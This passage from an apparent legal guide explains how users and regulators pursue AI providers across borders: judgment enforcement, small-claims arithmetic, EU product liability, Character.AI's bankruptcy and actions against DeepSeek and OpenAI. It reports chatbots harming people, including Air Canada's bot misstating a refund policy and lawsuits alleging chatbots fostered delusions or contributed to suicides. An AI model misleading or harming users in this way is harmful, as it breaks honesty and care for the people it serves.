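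Collecting from an Irish subsidiary is realistic. A user who wins a judgment in Lyon can enforce it in Ireland without an Irish court first approving it. She asks the French court for a certificate, has it translated if necessary and instructs enforcement officers in Ireland. She can also look for money that the company holds in France. A company that employs people and pays tax in Dublin has little reason to let matters go that far. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 has applied between Britain and the EU since 1 July 2025, so an English judgment in a case begun after that date can also be enforced in Ireland, but an Irish court has to approve it first.

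Recovering money from an American company with no assets in Europe is harder. The United States has signed but not ratified the Hague convention, so state law decides whether a European judgment is recognised. California, like most states, has a statute based on a uniform model. Its courts recognise a foreign judgment for money that is final and enforceable where it was given. They must refuse if that country's courts do not offer due process or if the court had no jurisdiction over the defendant. They may refuse if the defendant did not get notice in time to defend the case, or if the claimant sued in breach of an agreement to settle the dispute elsewhere.

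A French judge can ignore a clause that requires a consumer to sue in San Francisco, but a Californian judge might enforce the clause by refusing to recognize her French judgment. Recognition should be much easier where the provider has agreed to the user's local courts, as OpenAI and Anthropic have for British users, because the claimant can point to that consent. She would still need to file a separate lawsuit in California, and the filing fee could use up most of the 240 euros.

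Chinese courts recognise foreign judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. France, Italy and Spain have treaties with China that cover civil judgments. Germany, Britain and the United States do not, but a court in Wuhan recognised a Californian judgment in 2017 and the Shanghai Maritime Court recognised an English one in 2022. Since then, China's Supreme People's Court has told judges that reciprocity can exist if the other country's law would allow recognition of a Chinese judgment. The claimant submits translated and certified documents to an intermediate court where the defendant is based or has property. The court may refuse if the defendant was not properly served or the foreign court lacked a proper connection to the dispute. Under a 2023 amendment, it also treats the foreign court as lacking jurisdiction if the parties had agreed to use another court exclusively.

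DeepSeek (2026) names Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. as the operator of its service and states that either side "has the right" to sue at the court for its registered office. Chinese judges generally presume that a clause naming one country's courts is exclusive unless it states otherwise, though a European reader might take this wording to leave other courts open. A Hangzhou court could therefore refuse to enforce a French judgment against DeepSeek. Starting the French case is also slow because China does not accept service by post from abroad, and papers have to go through its Ministry of Justice, which can take many months.

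She could instead sue in Hangzhou from the start. DeepSeek's terms preserve consumers' mandatory rights, and the court fee would be about 50 yuan, less than €10. But as a foreigner, she would also have to prove her identity with certified documents, plead in Chinese, and probably hire a local lawyer, which would cost far more than her claim.

### Whether the claim is worth bringing

A rough calculation can settle whether to go to court:

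*value of the claim = chance of winning × chance of collecting × sum − cost*

The table applies the formula to the bookkeeper's 240 euros. **Every probability and cost in it is an assumption**, chosen for illustration. The cost covers fees, translation and service of documents. The chance of collecting is the chance that the company pays, or has assets in the EU that can be seized, without a second lawsuit abroad.

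| Defendant | Chance of winning | Chance of collecting | Expected recovery | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French company | 60% | 95% | €137 | €20 | €117 |
| Irish subsidiary of a US company | 60% | 85% | €122 | €30 | €92 |
| US company with no EU assets | 60% | 40% | €58 | €60 | −€2 |
| Chinese company with no EU assets | 60% | 5% | €7 | €120 | −€113 |

The bookkeeper's chance of winning is the same in every row because the same French court would apply much the same consumer law. The rows differ in collection and cost. In practice, she might be more likely to win against the Chinese company, since a defendant that ignores the case can lose by default, but the claim against it would be worth minus €108 even if she were certain to win.

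The American row is the most sensitive to the assumptions. The claim breaks even if the chance of collecting is about 42%, and is worth €55 if the chance is 80%. A well-known company that wants European customers may well pay, but a two-person start-up in Texas may ignore the claim. Against the Chinese company, she would need an 83% chance of collecting to break even. If the case takes five hours and she values her time at €15 an hour, every row falls by €75, leaving €42 for the French company and €17 for the Irish one.

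By the same calculation, an American user's $240 claim against Anthropic in San Francisco is worth about $92 if the hearing is remote, assuming a 60% chance of winning, a 95% chance of collecting and $45 in costs. A $300 flight makes it a clear loss. The chargeback should come before suing because it costs nothing, so even with a one in three chance of success it is worth €80, more than suing either of the foreign companies without EU assets.

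### Claims against the company that uses the AI

Few small-claims cases by users against AI developers are on record. Users may sue and win more often than the record suggests, because many small-claims courts do not publish their decisions and a company can end a case by refunding the money before the hearing. Most public accounts are complaints, such as *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, in which a subscriber on OpenAI's forum says their appeals were denied and their business plan was not refunded. The complaint is unconfirmed, and the subscriber mentions having used a public coupon code the day before.

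The best-known small recovery over an AI system came from an airline. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. Its reply was that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

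In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also did not accept that Moffatt should have checked one page of the site against another. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms as well, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees.

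Moffatt sued Air Canada as the chatbot's deployer, so he did not have to find out who built it or where its servers were. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI service in its own work or offers it to its customers. Air Canada was within the tribunal's reach and could easily pay. If a foreign supplier was at fault, it was up to the airline to recover the loss. The decision does not bind other courts, and a deployer can try to limit its liability in its terms. Nor does the decision help the bookkeeper, who bought her private subscription directly from the provider. But if she had bought the same assistant through a French reseller, she could probably have claimed against the reseller, even if the model ran in Hangzhou.

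## Claims for serious harm and claims against an insolvent provider

The bookkeeper's €240 claim barely justified a court fee. If she had instead asked her private assistant whether two medicines were safe together, trusted a wrong answer and suffered permanent kidney damage, her claim might be worth €500,000, and suing a foreign provider would be more practical.

The formula from the refund case still applies, and these numbers are also invented. Suppose she has a 40% chance of winning, since an injury is harder to prove than an unpaid refund. Suing an Irish subsidiary, with a 95% chance of collecting and €60,000 in costs, is worth €130,000 on average. If she sues an American company with no European assets, she can now afford a second case in California to have her French judgment recognised. That might put the chance of collecting at 80% and the costs at €90,000, making the claim worth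 €70,000. Suing a Chinese company, with a 10% chance of collecting and €110,000 in costs, would still lose her money, €90,000 on average.

Lawyers will also take a case of this size. American injury lawyers commonly work for a share of the award, often about a third, so the client pays no fee if the case fails. France forbids fees that depend entirely on the result, though a lawyer may add a success bonus to a basic fee.

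She also needs evidence that only the provider has, such as safety tests and records of earlier complaints. French judges can order a party to produce particular documents, but France has nothing like American discovery, in which each side must hand over large parts of its files. A US statute, section 1782, partly fills the gap by letting someone with a case abroad ask a federal court to order a company in its district to produce evidence. She could therefore sue in Lyon and request OpenAI's documents in San Francisco. The judge may refuse, and the statute is little use against a company in Hangzhou.

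People with similar losses can share the cost of suing. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, approved consumer organisations can seek compensation for a group of consumers, including in another member state's courts. France, which widened its group actions in 2025, requires people to opt in, while the Netherlands generally includes residents unless they opt out. Group actions work well when thousands of people have lost much the same thing, for example in a data breach. They suit the bookkeeper's injury less well, because a court would have to examine her medical history separately.

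### The EU's new product liability rules

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not negligent, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Providers cannot limit this liability in their terms, so the caps described in the last section would not apply.

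Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. If an assistant wiped the bookkeeper's family photos and her clients' tax papers, she could claim the cost of restoring the photos but not the tax papers. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own.

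Her medicine case is harder, because the directive excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A provider could argue that a wrong answer about medicines is also just information. The bookkeeper would reply that the software that generated the answer was defective, for instance because it lacked a safeguard for drug interactions. Her reply seems stronger, since the directive names AI systems as products and treats an unsafe function as a possible defect, but no court has decided the point.

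She has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Two sets of rules make this easier:

- **Disclosure.** Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumptions.** The court presumes a defect if the provider fails to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

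The old rules cover a chatbot launched in November 2026, before the new rules start. If the chatbot is substantially modified after the start date, including through an update, the new rules cover the modified version. Claimants should therefore record the date and the model version.

A directive also has to pass into national law before an individual can use it against a company. Member states had until 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's 1989 product liability act. Claimants elsewhere can check their own state's measures in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, before relying on the new rules. Governments miss such deadlines, and France put the 1985 directive into national law nearly ten years late. Where a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and a victim may have a claim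 against the state.

### Who in the EU answers for a foreign chatbot

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes the importer that places the product on the EU market and the manufacturer's authorised representative liable. If there is neither, a fulfilment company that stores or ships the product is liable. If the victim can find none of these, she can ask a distributor to name a liable party in the EU or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace if an average consumer would think that the marketplace itself was supplying the product.

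These rules suit physical goods better than online services. A chatbot needs no warehousing, so no fulfilment company is involved. There is an importer only if an EU company supplies the service, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's Irish subsidiaries do, whereas DeepSeek contracts directly from Hangzhou.

A claim against the authorised representative is more promising. The directive's definition covers anyone in the EU with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer on specified tasks. The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint such a representative, unless the model is openly released and poses no systemic risk. A representative appointed under the AI Act could plausibly owe an entire injury award, unlike one appointed under the Data Act. A claim against a representative appointed only for data protection is weaker, because its tasks have little to do with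 product safety.

The table applies these rules to a user in France. Except for the Le Chat row, the entries are interpretations of the text that no court has tested.

| Service | Possible defendant in the EU | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Le Chat | Mistral, as manufacturer | Clear |
| ChatGPT or Claude, bought directly | Irish subsidiary, as importer | Good |
| DeepSeek model that a Lyon host sells under its own brand | The host, as manufacturer | Good |
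| DeepSeek's phone app | The app store, if it counts as a distributor and names nobody | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek in a browser | An authorised representative, if there is one | Weak |

So a purely online foreign chatbot may have no local defendant at all, and its victims are left with the manufacturer.

Well-funded European claimants can win against an American AI company in their own country's courts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in a copyright case against two OpenAI companies. GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that this was itself copying, and that OpenAI rather than its users was responsible for the output. It ordered OpenAI to stop and to disclose information about its use of the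 lyrics, and held it liable for damages. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the ruling isn't final. GEMA had advantages that an injured person lacks, including about 100,000 members, its own legal staff and proof that anyone could reproduce by typing a prompt.

### Injury suits in the United States

The first prominent lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot was against Character.AI, an American service where users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it, in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design, but not those about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

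Other families also sued. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists three suits from September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, over children's suicides and other harm. None of these cases produced a verdict. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled them for an undisclosed amount. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026. The settlements suggest that the claims had value, but they set no precedent, and later claimants have no figure to work from.

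OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued it in August 2025 over his suicide. The company denied that ChatGPT caused his death and argued that he had misused it. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November. One of the plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, who lives in Ontario, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into a delusion that he had made a great mathematical discovery.

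A foreigner like Brooks can always sue a company in its home state, but under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, an American judge can dismiss or pause a case that a foreign court could handle more suitably. Judges give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court than to a local's. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), families from Norway and Sweden sued a Californian maker of heart valves. The California Supreme Court upheld an order pausing the cases so they could proceed in Scandinavia, even though the company had designed the valves in California.

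An AI claimant can partly answer this, because the decisions about a model's training and safeguards may all have been made in San Francisco by staff based there, while the evidence abroad may be only a phone and some medical records. But much the same was true of the valves. Even if the bookkeeper persuades the judge to keep her case, the court may apply French law, which would probably rule out the punitive damages that make American awards so large.

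A claimant who loses on this point can still benefit. To get the case paused, Shiley agreed to accept the jurisdiction of the Scandinavian courts, produce documents and employees there, and pay any final judgment. A similar promise would remove most of the bookkeeper's difficulty in collecting from an American company.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

All of this assumes that the defendant can pay. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which lets it keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without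 them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that it was losing $8–9 million a month in August.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims the company holds, for $20 million. The cash part of the Smirks and Pangs bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales bring in about $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts, and the costs of the case come out of that first. Smirks and Pangs may take on some debts as part of its bid. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and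 8 December.

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, so anyone with a pending claim has to file it with the bankruptcy court instead. Injured people usually rank as general unsecured creditors, behind secured lenders, the lawyers running the bankruptcy and most wage claims. Customers who prepaid for a personal service they never received may have priority for up to $3,800 each, so a subscriber owed $240 could be paid before a bereaved family owed millions.

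Garcia and the other families had settled on secret terms. Any settlement money still unpaid when the company filed would probably rank with the unsecured debts. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early court papers it reviewed about how the company would treat the lawsuits.

Claimants can't expect to bring their claims against the new owner of the assets either. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it is selling the assets free and clear of all claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. But in a case about General Motors' faulty ignition switches, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that such a sale did not bind people who never received proper notice of it, though the Delaware court need not follow that ruling. People the chatbot harms after the sale can sue the new owner.

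Even a state government can lose its choice of court when it sues a bankrupt company. The US law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that California sued the former 23andMe, a bankrupt genetic-testing company, in California state court. The bankruptcy court ordered California to drop its claims for money.

American families had every advantage of a domestic defendant here, including a home court and a judge who had let the claims proceed. Their best protection was probably a second defendant that could pay, such as Google in several of the suits. A liability insurer can serve the same purpose. The EU directive also helps because an importer remains liable when the manufacturer fails. Member states may set up compensation schemes for cases where nobody solvent is left, but they don't have to. A foreign claimant can file a claim in an American bankruptcy on the same form as an American, usually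 without a lawyer, but must meet the court's deadline.

Users' chats were among the assets for sale at Character.ai. Harrison Dupré counts about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors, whose records include chat logs, locations and risk scores. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on any sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract omitted all nine. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer's contract depended on a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent, and that the contract's privacy promises end when the sale closes.

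The company answers that it is selling a working service to a new operator, not data to a data broker, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data will transfer. This meets part of the objection, but Jones points out that deleting a teenager's chats does not remove what a model learned from them. Jones also notes that the Federal Trade Commission has previously ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly collected data. The states asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it.

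Adult users' chats go to the buyer unless the court rules otherwise. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company reminded users that they could export their data or delete their accounts. Users who want to do either should do so before the sale closes, which the company expects around 31 December.

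## What regulators can enforce at home and abroad

A regulator can act when a lawsuit isn't worth bringing. It pays for its own investigation, and one order can change a service for every user in the country. But a regulator may find it even harder than a user would to collect money abroad. A Californian court may recognise a French judgment awarding damages to a user, but California's statute on foreign judgments excludes fines, and courts in most countries also refuse to collect another government's penalties.

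The table lists a regulator's main tools, starting with those that depend most on the provider's cooperation.

| Tool | Who has to act | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | The provider | Local staff or a representative who must answer |
| Binding order | The provider | Local assets, or the provider's wish to stay in the market |
| Fine | The provider, or whoever holds its money | Bank accounts, property, income passing through local payment companies |
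| App-store removal | Apple and Google | The stores' own exposure to local law |
| Network block | Local internet companies | Their offices and licences in the country |
| Criminal referral | Police and prosecutors | Managers who live in the country or travel there |

A free service gives a regulator less to seize, because no subscription money passes through local banks.

### Requests and orders

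US state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026. A subpoena is a demand for information, not a finding of wrongdoing. Because OpenAI's headquarters and most of its staff are in the United States, a US judge can order it to comply and punish it for contempt if it refuses.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had limited leverage over DeepSeek, which had no office in Italy and had not appointed an EU representative. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante disagreed because people in Italy were using the service, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data. The order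 mentions criminal penalties and fines for noncompliance.

On the day of the order, DeepSeek's app was gone from the stores, but its website still worked and existing users could log in. Staff at Italy's competition authority were still able to use the web version on 10 December 2025, when it answered them in Italian (AGCM, 2025). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market, which is true of the app but not of the website.

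AGCM had its own case against DeepSeek, for not warning users clearly enough that its answers could be false. DeepSeek told AGCM that it had no offices outside China, but it attended a hearing and offered binding commitments to display permanent warnings in Italian, translate its terms into Italian, and work to reduce false answers. AGCM accepted these on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding an infringement. If DeepSeek breaks the commitments, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, though it would have trouble collecting. DeepSeek probably cooperated with AGCM because adding a banner is easy, whereas obeying the Garante's order to stop processing Italians' data would have meant changing where it keeps its data or leaving Italy.

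South Korea got DeepSeek to make more changes. Its Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) announced an investigation on 7 February 2025, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads later that month. The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent user data to at least three companies in China and one in the United States without clear consent, as CADE's *Privacy violations* reports. One recipient was Volcano Engine, a cloud service linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law, and by 10 April it had stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine.

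In its findings of 24 April, the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred and appoint a representative in Korea. Under Korean law, a company that accepts such a recommendation within ten days is treated as having received a formal order and must report on its compliance within 60 days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek also added age checks and fixed several security flaws. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the matter as concluded on 27 November 2025. The PIPC can check what the app does in Korea, but it must rely largely on DeepSeek's word that a company in Beijing deleted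 the old prompts.

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) can go to court against companies with subsidiaries in Dublin. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using European users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. Meta had paused similar training in June 2024 after talks with the DPC, and resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices and a better way to object. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts both as successes achieved without a fine.

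### Fines

After a data breach at ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI on 30 March from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI itself blocked Italian users. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI then published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, introduced an age check, and restored the service at the end of April.

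The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without identifying a legal basis for using personal data and had not reported the breach to the regulator. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2025 a court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount. The guarantee is a useful protection against a foreign company because the regulator can collect from the guarantor if it wins.

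On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI because the Garante had no power to make it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority of the member state where a company has its main or only EU establishment generally leads on cross-border cases involving that company. OpenAI had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were over by then, and it had sent Ireland the file on those that were continuing. The judge held that the date of the final decision determines which authority is competent, so the entire case should have moved to Ireland. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

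Christakis and Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling creates a gap, because Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. They add that about a dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which could escape all their pending fines by opening an EU office and having it recognised in time. I find this a serious objection. The judge wanted one clear rule so that two authorities would not claim the same case, but her rule may leave some cases with no authority. However, a DeepSeek office in the EU would give regulators an entity to issue orders to and assets to seize in future cases. The judgment is also only a first-instance decision by a single judge, and authorities elsewhere in the EU need not follow it.

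The fine is Europe's only one for the launch of ChatGPT or a similar service, though it has sometimes been described as the only one for generative AI. In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million.

A regulator can collect a fine from a company with a local establishment, but a court may still annul it. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, which has its European headquarters there. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

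Fines can be hard to enforce against a company with no local establishment. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos of faces from the web and sells a face-search tool to police. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed its order. There is no public record of Clearview paying any of this. It has no EU office and no significant European business to lose, and it denies that the GDPR applies to it.

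European regulators and campaigners have started to look at the people who run Clearview AI. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, and in October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Even a successful prosecution may only make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

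### Going around the provider

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did not comply. BlnBDI could have fined the company but chose not to because it had no way to enforce a fine in China, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. Instead, on 27 June it reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (BlnBDI, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025).

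Both companies refused to remove the app. According to BlnBDI's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, the commissioner planned to appeal through the stores' complaint procedures and then, if necessary, use the Act's non-binding dispute settlement.

*From Transfers to Takedowns*, published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, summarises Theodore Christakis's argument against Berlin's approach. He thinks Berlin used the wrong tool, because a notice of this kind only tells a store about an allegation and leaves Apple and Google to decide a difficult question of data protection law. He would prefer a binding order under Article 9 of the same Act, which the company could appeal, and only as a last resort against companies that have no EU base and refuse to cooperate. He also argues that DeepSeek collects data directly from its users, which EU guidance does not count as a "transfer" to China. Berlin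 can answer that its complaint also covered DeepSeek passing the data on to Chinese contractors. His point about the notice seems right, and the stores' refusal supports it.

Apple can quickly remove an app from its App Store worldwide when it wants to, as it did with the companion chatbot Talkie in November 2026 after ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on the app's characters and children (Seyfferth, 2026, *Apple entfernt den KI-Chatbot Talkie weltweit aus dem App Store*). But removing an app from a store does not close its website, and it generally leaves the app on phones that already have it.

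To close the website to local users, a government must order internet companies to stop connecting customers to it. This network block doesn't need the provider's consent, but users can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. The Garante addressed its DeepSeek order to the two DeepSeek companies, not to Italian internet companies, which helps explain why the site kept working.

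A government can also stop its own agencies from buying a product. A US order published on 20 October 2026 requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products, including third-party products developed using DeepSeek. According to Cornelißen's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026), agencies have 60 days to ask for an exception, and the order does not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The order does not stop private users from using DeepSeek, but software companies that sell to the government now have a reason to drop it.

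### The EU AI Act and foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, are models that can do many tasks. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. For models already on the market by 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

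A foreign developer generally has to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, which checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU that holds the documentation, but this doesn't help it collect a fine for the developer's breach, which falls on the developer and not the representative.

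Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules itself. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million. On paper, at least, the limit is proportionally much harsher for a small foreign developer than for a large one.

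Later amendments mostly concern other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone most rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. They did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. There is no public record of a fine under those powers, which is unsurprising after four months, and an early request for documents might not become public.

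The Commission can enforce its decisions most easily against companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have Irish subsidiaries and many European customers. It would have much the same trouble as the Garante collecting a fine from a developer in Hangzhou with no EU assets. It could put more pressure on European companies that use or resell the developer's model. But an order to withdraw an open-weight model cannot erase the copies people have already downloaded.

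### Making a GDPR complaint

Suppose the provider that banned the bookkeeper's private account also refuses to give her a copy of her chats. Under the GDPR she can ask for her personal data, and the provider has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. If it refuses or ignores her, she can complain free of charge to the data protection authority where she lives or works, or where the breach took place. For her, that is the French authority, the CNIL. Her complaint should include her request, the provider's reply and the dates. What happens next depends on where the provider is established:

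- **France.** The CNIL can handle a complaint about Mistral itself.
- **Another EU country.** The CNIL passes a complaint about ChatGPT to Ireland's DPC as lead authority, because OpenAI's EU establishment is there. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, decides.
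- **No EU country.** The CNIL can act against DeepSeek without waiting for a lead authority, but it has no one in the EU to enforce its decision against.

A user who complains to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, deals with it throughout. If the authorities reject her complaint, the CNIL issues the rejection so that she can challenge it in a French court.

The GDPR has some exceptions to the lead authority's role. A local authority can handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, if the lead authority does not take it over. It can also impose temporary measures in an emergency. The Rome court found that neither exception applied to OpenAI's case.

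If a company with no EU office has appointed a GDPR representative, the CNIL can write to that representative. But under EU guidance the representative is not liable for the company's own breaches, so it will not pay the company's fine.

If the CNIL tells her nothing for three months, she can take the authority to court. No general deadline currently applies to final decisions, and cross-border cases often take years. Authorities in France and Poland received complaints about ChatGPT in 2023, but by March 2026 the Garante was the only EU authority that had published a final decision about the period of ChatGPT's launch. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will normally give the lead authority 15 months to draft a decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Complaints are also rising. BlnBDI's *Zahl der Datenschutzeingaben um 50 Prozent gestiegen* (2026) reports a 50% increase in submissions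 in 2025, partly because AI chatbots make it easier for people to find the authority and write to it.

A successful complaint to the regulator can get the user the chats, but any fine goes to the state. To get compensation, she has to sue the provider, which the GDPR lets her do in France.

### Who pays for a ban

Critics of bans argue that they hurt local users more than the provider. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, users lost the service overnight, while OpenAI lost one national market for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for ways around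 the ban and use of Tor, a browser that hides the user's location, both rose. Output may have recovered because many people got around the ban, and those who did gained little protection from it.

A ban also doesn't affect data the provider already has. If Apple and Google had removed DeepSeek's app in Germany, its users' existing chats would have stayed on servers in China.

Defenders of the ban argue that it got results a slower procedure might not have. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits it with the privacy notice, the opt-out and the age check, which changed a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The Forum also says that pressure from European investigations helped push OpenAI to establish a European presence. That may be partly true, but OpenAI had set up its Irish company six days before the ban, according to the court record.

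I think the reply works for a provider that wants to come back. OpenAI in 2023 and DeepSeek in South Korea both made changes during short interruptions, after regulators told them what to fix. Clearview had hardly any lawful European business that a ban could threaten. DeepSeek in Italy falls in between. It gave up the app but kept the website, and the people who lost most were probably those who wouldn't think to look for it in a browser.

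## Access by the United States government

A regulator can fine a provider or force its app out of a market, but it can't stop another government from ordering that provider to hand over chats. The United States has the widest reach because American companies run many AI services. Its police and prosecutors use the Stored Communications Act of 1986 to get evidence of crimes. Its intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners under separate, looser rules.

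### A criminal request, step by step

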